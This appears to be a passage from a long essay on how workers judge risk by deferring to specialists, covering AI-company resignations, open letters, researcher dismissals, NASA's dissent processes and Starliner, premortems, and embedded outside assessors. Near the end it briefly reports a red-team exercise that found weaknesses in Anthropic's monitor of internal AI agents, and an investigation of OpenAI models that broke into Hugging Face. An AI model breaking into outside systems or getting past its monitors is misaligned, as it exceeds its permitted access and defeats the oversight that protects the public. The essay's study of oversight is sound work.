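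People who quit can also deceive themselves. Zarkesh came to think better of Anthropic's rivals during three months of conversations with people outside the company. He may have escaped a bias, or he may have picked up the views of a new group while looking for reassurance that he had been right to quit. Probably both happened to some extent, so his argument about rivals has to be judged on its merits.

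Publicity is an even poorer guide. Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's 2024 post, which made nearly the same argument, had 6.1 million. The public was already turning against data centres by the time Coxon wrote, and once a warning starts to spread, people repeat it partly because others have.

### Who signs letters, and who does not

Open letters should be a better measure of staff opinion than resignations, because employees give up much less by signing than by quitting. The largest so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan, writing a day earlier, reports more than 1,300 signatures.

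*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The company had about 1,700 employees in late 2024 and has almost certainly grown since, so these signatories were probably well under a quarter of its staff.

The other three quarters did not necessarily disagree. Some may never have read the letter, and others may have feared for their jobs or disliked involving the government. The signatories also did not declare their own work unacceptable. A person can want the whole industry to be able to slow down and still think her company should keep going until the industry does.

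A very high proportion of signatures can be just as hard to interpret. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Obsolete's reporter later spoke to at least one signatory who had changed their mind after more information came out. Refusing to sign stands out when nine in ten colleagues have signed, so the last few hundred signatures may show little about what those people thought.

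Letters have one clear use, which is to show people they are not alone. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. Reece (2026) quotes their explanation that the pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

An anonymous survey that reached people who don't sign things would avoid some of these problems. The figures journalists usually quote come from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. This is close to Hubinger's estimate, but the survey is four years old and covered researchers in the field generally. The network engineer wants to know whether staff at frontier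 companies think their employer's work is acceptable, and the survey didn't measure that.

### Bargaining power and its limits

The engineer's argument assumes that specialists who objected would be heard, which is true for a small group of them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers so scarce that companies have offered the most sought-after ones hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of OpenAI's researchers publicly attacked a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan to give the group a further $25 million. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the real reason for the company's policy was the growing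 capability of its models.

Such a researcher's silence is therefore more informative than that of a junior tester, who may have nothing to bargain with. But few of the most powerful researchers are silent. Their influence gives them another reason to stay, since a company has little need to please people who have left.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, whom newspapers identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its stated reason was that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Some of the alleged misconduct involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models. All three had been discussing AI risk publicly. In September, Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%,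 and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

A week later the three denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, saying they had acted within the working norms of the time. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator. The three warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak because nobody could tell which ordinary conduct might get someone dismissed next. OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports.

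The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that guards dangerous technology has good reason to control its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a sensible rule. But if the dismissals frightened people, silence at OpenAI is now less reassuring, whatever the three had done. Suppose half of a company's specialists are seriously worried, and 60% of those say so. Then about 29% of the silent specialists are worried. If fear halves the share of worried specialists who speak up, that figure rises to 41%.

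### Whether safety-minded people should stay

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether they should work at these companies. There is a case for staying even if the company is irresponsible. Suppose ten of its 1,000 researchers care about AI escaping human control and most of its leaders do not. Those ten could still monitor how colleagues use the newest models, collect evidence of dangerous behaviour and build cheap safeguards that nobody else would have built. If they all left, the company would carry on without those safeguards.

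Critics of this plan reply that almost every useful safeguard slows somebody down, and that ten people in a company of a thousand can expect perhaps 1% of the computing power, or less. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Leike said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and the company dissolved the team when its leaders left.

An employee's decision to stay can also mislead outsiders. Employees who want to keep their influence tend to be careful in public, and a researcher who talks cheerfully about technical progress on a podcast may leave listeners thinking that everything is under control. The same researcher may be objecting forcefully in an internal channel that the network engineer never reads. Coxon said executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

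In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Robinson had already decided to leave, with some hesitation. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues had rarely had time even to consider them. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety has to come from outside the companies.

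Whether the case for staying or leaving is stronger depends on the person. Staying makes sense for someone who can name something the company did differently because she was there, and whose successor would probably be less careful. The case is weak for someone who has spent two years expecting to gain influence soon. Researchers who leave can still use what they know, since outside evaluators and regulators also need people who understand the models.

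People on both sides of the debate over whether to work at AI companies can agree about the danger but disagree about where a worried person does the most good. Two researchers might each put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and one might leave while the other stays because they have different opinions of their own influence. A network engineer who works with them can't infer from their choices alone that they disagree about the danger.

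### What the engineer can conclude, and whom to ask

An employee at an AI company can conclude that some of the people who know most about the danger take it very seriously, because they have said so. What they say is much better evidence of their views than the fact that they still work there. She can reasonably defer to them about how models behave and give great weight to their estimates of the risk, though these vary widely. She cannot infer whether the work is acceptable from their decision to stay or from a few resignations.

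An employee who draws conclusions from her colleagues' behaviour should also remember that they may be drawing conclusions from hers. If the alignment researchers are reassured by the hundreds of sensible engineers who have stayed, while the engineers are reassured by the alignment researchers, each group is relying on a judgement that the other has not made.

Staff would do far better to ask colleagues about their motives than to infer them from behavior. A specialist who works in the same building will usually spare half an hour, and a few direct questions distinguish motives that lead to the same behavior.

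| Question | What the answer helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe from the models we have now, and from the ones we plan to build? | Low risk today and low risk overall |
| Would you think this work acceptable if no other company were doing it? | A belief that the work is safe enough and a belief that rivals are worse |
| What have you objected to, and what changed as a result? | Real influence and the hope of it |
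| What would make you refuse or resign, and how would you find out that it had happened? | A limit the person has thought about and a habit of staying |
| Which of this have you examined yourself, and whom are you trusting for the rest? | The person's own assessment and deference to someone else |

Suppose an alignment researcher tells the engineer that the risk is about 10%, that she would stop at once if everyone else did, and that her view of the rivals comes from the company's leaders. The engineer now has a specialist's estimate of the danger. She has also learned that the case for continuing depends on a claim about other companies, and the researcher is no more an expert on those than the engineer is. The engineer could look into that claim herself, perhaps by talking to people who work at those companies. Zarkesh did this only after he had resigned.

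Asking colleagues whether their shares in the company affect their judgement is less likely to help, because people who are fooling themselves will sincerely answer no. An employee can also ask someone without shares, such as an outside evaluator, the same questions she asks her colleagues and see whether the answers differ.

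## Ways to rely on specialists and keep the checks

An engineer who questions her colleagues one by one depends on their patience and her own nerve. An organization can make such questions routine by giving someone the job of asking them, or by changing how people prepare for a decision. People keep quiet for different reasons, and no single arrangement deals with all of them, though Gogoll goes too far in claiming that one remedy alone achieves nothing.

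### A second chain of command

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have nothing to do with cost or schedule. NASA first gave this power to selected experts, then from 2006 moved it into its existing engineering departments.

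A technical authority is a person or office that must approve decisions about technical safety and does not answer to the project's managers. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains how this works at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Engineering, safety and health each have a chain of authority that runs down from the NASA Administrator alongside the chain of project managers. The lead systems engineer usually holds the engineering authority on a project, and can take a disagreement with the project manager to the heads of engineering.

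Anyone who thinks a decision is wrong can also file a formal dissent, which the technical authority has to help them pursue:

1. Both sides agree on a written description of what they disagree about.
2. Each side sets out the risks as it sees them.
3. They identify the exact points of disagreement, and a manager decides.
4. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, she can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

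NASA forbids retaliation for dissent. Technical authorities are also supposed to look for people who disagree before anyone files a formal dissent, which could help those too frightened or too junior to start the process themselves. A mere preference does not qualify. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older guide, gives the example "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

These arrangements address credibility attenuation and obedience. An engineering request like Rodney Rocha's for pictures of Columbia's wing now has its own route to top management. The main drawback is delay. Hyde and colleagues describe "churn", in which a project has accepted a risk but people keep arguing about it because nobody has filed a dissent and forced an answer.

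Under the process, dissenters are also expected to give a well-supported argument based on data. That is reasonable for most disputes, but Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his worry about cold seals, so he might have struggled to meet the standard. Requiring good data for a dissent can put the burden of proof back on the person who is worried.

### Starliner, and two views of the same decision

In June 2024 Boeing's new Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of about a week. Five of its manoeuvring thrusters failed on the approach. The crew and controllers got four of them working again and docked. Engineers then spent two months trying to decide whether the capsule could bring the crew home.

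Ground tests showed that a Teflon part swelled when heated and restricted propellant flow. But nobody could tell how much use the thrusters could withstand before they weakened, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty and fly the astronauts home on a SpaceX Dragon capsule. Officials said the decision was unanimous.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA, concluded in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice in the process". It also found that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe, instead of making dissenters prove that it was not. By the panel's account, NASA had corrected the mistake it made the night before Challenger's launch.

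A NASA investigation team later interviewed 66 people and heard a quite different account. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the team's finding that technical authorities and others "felt their input was undervalued or ignored". More data analysis happened only after what the team called "governance intervention". Many people thought the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office in charge of Starliner, had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee remembered colleagues asking, "Why bother?" *We failed them* (2026), in The Space Review, reports that some also felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe.

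Both accounts could be accurate. The panel sat in on senior reviews and judged the result, while the investigators asked engineers and managers at every level what the arguments had been like. The investigators found that discussions improved later in the mission, after Boeing replaced some key people. NASA probably ended up demanding proof of safety, but for weeks before that, some of its own engineers thought it required proof of danger instead.

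Technical authority therefore seems to have helped, though this was a fairly easy test of it, because another capsule was available and Starliner had already met the test objectives that needed a crew. Caution turned out to be sensible, since a different thruster failed during the descent, and a crew would have died if its last backup had failed too.

The system did worse before the launch, which was the harder test. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without solving the overheating problem. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not work out how the backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters came to be waived, apparently without the data to justify it. One of those thrusters then failed during the descent. The Columbia board had wanted a technical authority to control such waivers.

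Starliner also revealed a gap in NASA's dissent process. In August 2024 officials explained that nobody had formally dissented because NASA had not yet made a decision. They were right under the rules, but this meant that people who believed their leaders had already chosen could not use NASA's main procedure for disagreeing until the choice was official and harder to change.

It was also unclear who would decide. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists overlapping roles among the investigators' findings, and notes that NASA's other teams felt excluded while the Commercial Crew Program felt overwhelmed by their input. Mission meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the crew's return was decided at one. Roulette, in a Reuters story, quotes an official who said there was no clear way to resolve conflicts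 between the teams. A member of the safety panel argued that formally declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it clear to everyone who had the authority. NASA did not make that declaration until February 2026, about 20 months later.

Even a well-placed, independent technical authority needs to know the hardware well enough to check what the contractor says. The investigators named NASA's hands-off approach to the contract as a root cause because it left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. NASA and Boeing were still working through the findings in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), so it is too early to say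 whether NASA has fixed any of these problems.

### Moving the decision to whoever knows most

Technical authority leaves the hierarchy in place and adds a second one. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe recommend something more flexible in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), a study of organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. They argue that in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem should make the decision, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop landings. This is meant to keep people with low status from staying silent. It is also meant to prevent structural secrecy, because the decision no longer has to wait for a summary to pass up the ranks.

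The evidence comes mostly from researchers who watched aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and a nuclear power plant at work. The researchers chose organizations that rarely failed, so the studies can't show how many unsafe organizations had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the US nuclear forces, which also seemed to have an excellent safety record.

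Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, and three colleagues also objected in 2009 that the organizations in these studies mostly repeat familiar work with equipment they understand well. People on the spot know their own part of a complex system, but they may not see how a sensible local decision will affect the rest. No Boeing engineer would have been a good choice to decide about MCAS alone, because each knew only part of it.

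The principle is also hard to follow when people are wrong about who knows most. On the Deepwater Horizon, the well site leaders deferred to the judgement of a supervisor with more drilling experience. Weick and Sutcliffe warn that experience is not the same as expertise, but nobody on the rig could easily have told them apart that evening. In a hybrid judgement, such as whether to launch Challenger, nobody knows most about the whole question.

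An organization can avoid much of the trouble with deferring to specialists by letting whoever sees a problem stop an operation, while leaving the authority to approve it where it is. If a sailor on an aircraft carrier halts landings by mistake, some aircraft circle for a few minutes. The drawback is false alarms, which cause little disruption on a carrier deck but much more on a launch pad.

### Writing an assessment down first

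None of these powers would have helped the operations lead, who had changed her mind about the leak and had nothing to dissent from. What she needed was a reason to state her earlier view. Before the launch review, the manager could ask each reviewer to answer two questions in writing:

- What would you conclude from your own work alone, and why?
- What do you believe now, and whose opinion changed your mind?

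Reviewers answer the first question before they hear from one another, and the second after the discussion. The operations lead would mention the fitting in her first answer and name the structures engineer in her second, so the manager would not mistake the second for a separate opinion. The software engineer should be free to write "no view" about the bracket, because invented opinions would add noise.

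Decent evidence supports having specialists write down their judgments before they see one another's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the length of a border. When students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In the Delphi method, people give anonymous written estimates, see a summary and then revise. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method and found that it beat ordinary discussion in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. Most of these studies used questions of fact or short-term forecasts, often with students, so they are only a rough guide to a launch review.

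People should probably share the facts behind their assessments before they share their conclusions. In the hidden-profile research, groups made worse use of facts after hearing what other members preferred.

The main burden is on the manager's time. In the earlier example of the tanks, the operations lead objected to 320 that the structures engineer had passed, and 35 of those were unsound. If every disagreement led to a conversation, the manager would have about nine conversations for each unsound tank the operations lead had objected to. That is worthwhile if the alternative is a lost rocket. Getting people to write anything honest before they talk is harder, because colleagues who share an office will have discussed the tank long before the form arrives.

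### Imagining that the launch has failed

A premortem is another way to bring out the same doubts. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. Once a team knows the plan, the leader tells everyone to imagine that it has failed disastrously. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have heard them all. Afterward, the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

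This suits people who have deferred, because they don't have to say what they believe. The operations lead could think the structures engineer was right and still write "the fitting leaked". It should also help people who fear seeming disloyal, since everyone has to find fault.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The study found that people gave more reasons when they treated an outcome as certain, but it did not test whether those reasons were correct. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list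 of pros and cons did. That is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment could not show that their final plans were better.

A premortem takes perhaps an hour and can produce a long list of unlikely disasters. Someone then has to decide which to investigate, and a team that holds a premortem before every launch may start repeating the same reasons for failure.

### Appointed critics and real ones

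Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory research, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The criticism works against full deference, because people who see an expert's assumptions challenged are less likely to accept them all.

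Criticism can make people less happy working together, though. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought agreement. But members of the second kind of group were happier with the result and more eager to keep working together.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that a devil's advocate can replace a sincere dissenter. In 2001 she and two colleagues compared groups containing each. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to agree with the position he had been told to argue. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

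Schwenk compared appointed critics with no criticism, while Nemeth compared them with real disagreement, so both can be right. A manager who has a sincere dissenter should listen to that person before appointing a critic. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups with a hidden profile did better when their members disagreed at the start, even if nobody favoured the right answer. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in the second version of their experiment, so this is not settled. A manager cannot make someone dissent sincerely, but he can invite people he knows to be doubtful and ask to hear from them directly. Marshall's managers could have asked for Boisjoly by name before accepting Thiokol's new recommendation.

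### Recording what one takes on trust

Most of these habits help reviewers say what they know. The person who decides needs a way to see how much of the decision rests on other people's word. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a written statement for this purpose. They worry that writing a good safety document, which used to show that somebody understood the system, no longer does so if a company is in a hurry or has an AI model produce the text.

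The decision maker starts with a claim that their understanding is good enough for one particular decision, and then has to support it.

1. They divide what they need to understand into four parts: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, what is at stake in the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making at all. Someone can understand the first three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.
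2. They mark each piece as direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means that they could reconstruct the reasoning and defend it themselves. Warranted deference means that they could not, but know what the piece is for and can give good grounds for trusting the people who produced it.
3. They list what they do not understand. For each item they record how far they grasp it, and separately whether the decision depends on grasping it.
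4. They write down any unease, even if they can't explain it, and look for its cause. If it survives the search, they treat it as an objection to the safety argument.

The two judgements in the third step matter most. If the decision does not depend on a gap, the decision maker can record the gap and move on, which Barrett and colleagues call felicitous ignorance. If it does, the decision maker can close the gap, find good grounds for deferring to someone about it, or decline to decide.

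They tried the method on an imaginary company that wanted an AI model to write software for robots that work beside people. Four team members spent 12 weeks on it, with help from a team leader and the method's inventor. One member recorded not knowing how the AI model worked inside, and judged that this did not matter because the safeguards did not depend on it. Another knew what the checks on the model's code were for but had never measured how well they worked, and the decision depended on that. The team ended up asking whether to pay for more work on safeguards instead of whether to use the model.

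A manager at the launch review might fill in part of such a statement like this.

| Part of the safety argument | Direct grasp or deference, and the grounds | What the manager does not understand | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new bracket will carry its load | Warranted deference to the structures engineer; a colleague repeated his calculation and technicians broke two brackets in tests | How the calculation works | No, only the result matters. Record it and move on |
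| The tank is sound | Deference to the structures engineer; the pressure drop is within his range, but nobody has checked his explanation | Whether anything except cold could cause the same drop | Yes. Ask everyone who has worked on the tank or its fill line |
| The software can steer the rocket | Deference to the software engineer, who tested it thoroughly | Whether the rocket has changed since her tests | Yes. Have her compare figures with the structures engineer |
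| A failed launch would be far worse than a delay | Direct grasp; the manager can defend the comparison | Nothing important | No gap to close |

Because of the second row, the manager would go to the operations lead with a question she could answer without contradicting anyone. But this works only if the manager notices the gap. A manager who found the cold explanation convincing might have written "warranted deference, excellent record" and left the next column blank. Michael Teal at Boeing did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, and he could have listed that gap only if he had thought to ask about it.

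It would help to add a question, for every piece taken on trust, about whether the specialist knows everything relevant that the person relying on them knows. The operations lead could fill in the same row, and she would answer no.

Barrett and colleagues have also designed tests of whether a decision maker's claims are true. In one, an expert plants errors in the safety argument to see if the decision maker finds them. In another, the expert changes one fact, such as a safeguard's reliability, and the decision maker predicts which conclusions no longer hold. In a third, the decision maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and then takes questions for 15 minutes. Nobody has yet tried these tests on decision makers, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. The trial shows only that people can fill in the statements and learn from doing so, as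 team members did when they found gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped write.

This takes time, and a busy executive could have an assistant or an AI model write a fluent statement that means nothing. A harder problem is that deference comes in chains. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that such trust is justified. If each of the first three has a 90% chance of being right to trust the next, and the chances are independent, there is only a 73% chance that all three are right. Hardwig's rule still applies, so the executive should at least be able to name the person at the end of the chain who has examined the evidence.

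### Assessors inside AI companies

Everyone in a chain like that may share an employer, a deadline and a set of assumptions. Outsiders might not share these, but those who test AI models have usually worked through an external connection, without seeing how the company runs its models internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for placing independent assessors inside the company, with much the same access to systems, documents and people as its own risk staff. Regulators already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

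METR carried out the first such assessment at a frontier AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face.

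The Anthropic pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find what insiders miss, even in three weeks. The OpenAI investigation shows how much such work depends on access. The assessors could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither visit tested whether a company would change its plans because of what an assessor found.

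Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting assessors on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised them employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, a company could remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body.

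Companies would take on some risk to their secrets and reputations, and staff would lose time to interviews. Embedding gives assessors some of the hands-on familiarity that Downer considers essential, but an assessor who works with the same engineers for two years may also pick up their assumptions. Replacing assessors regularly would protect their independence, but each new assessor would have to learn the system.

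### Legal protection for staff

Assessors depend on employees who will talk to them, and some employees fear for their jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain staff of frontier AI companies who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

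The updates may matter as much as the ban on retaliation, because many people stay silent when they believe speaking up would change nothing. If a case reaches court and the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company, which has the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The law has been in force for less than a year, and its special protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would probably not cover the network engineer. California's general whistleblower law does protect workers who report suspected lawbreaking. The special protections may also give little protection to a tester whose model seems only slightly off, because she may not have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger.

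The list of people to whom staff can safely report does not include outside assessors or journalists. After the dismissals at OpenAI, which partly concerned dealings with an outside evaluator, other employees may hesitate to answer an assessor's questions frankly. A company that hosts assessors could remove much of that hesitation by stating in writing what staff may tell them and by promising not to punish truthful answers.
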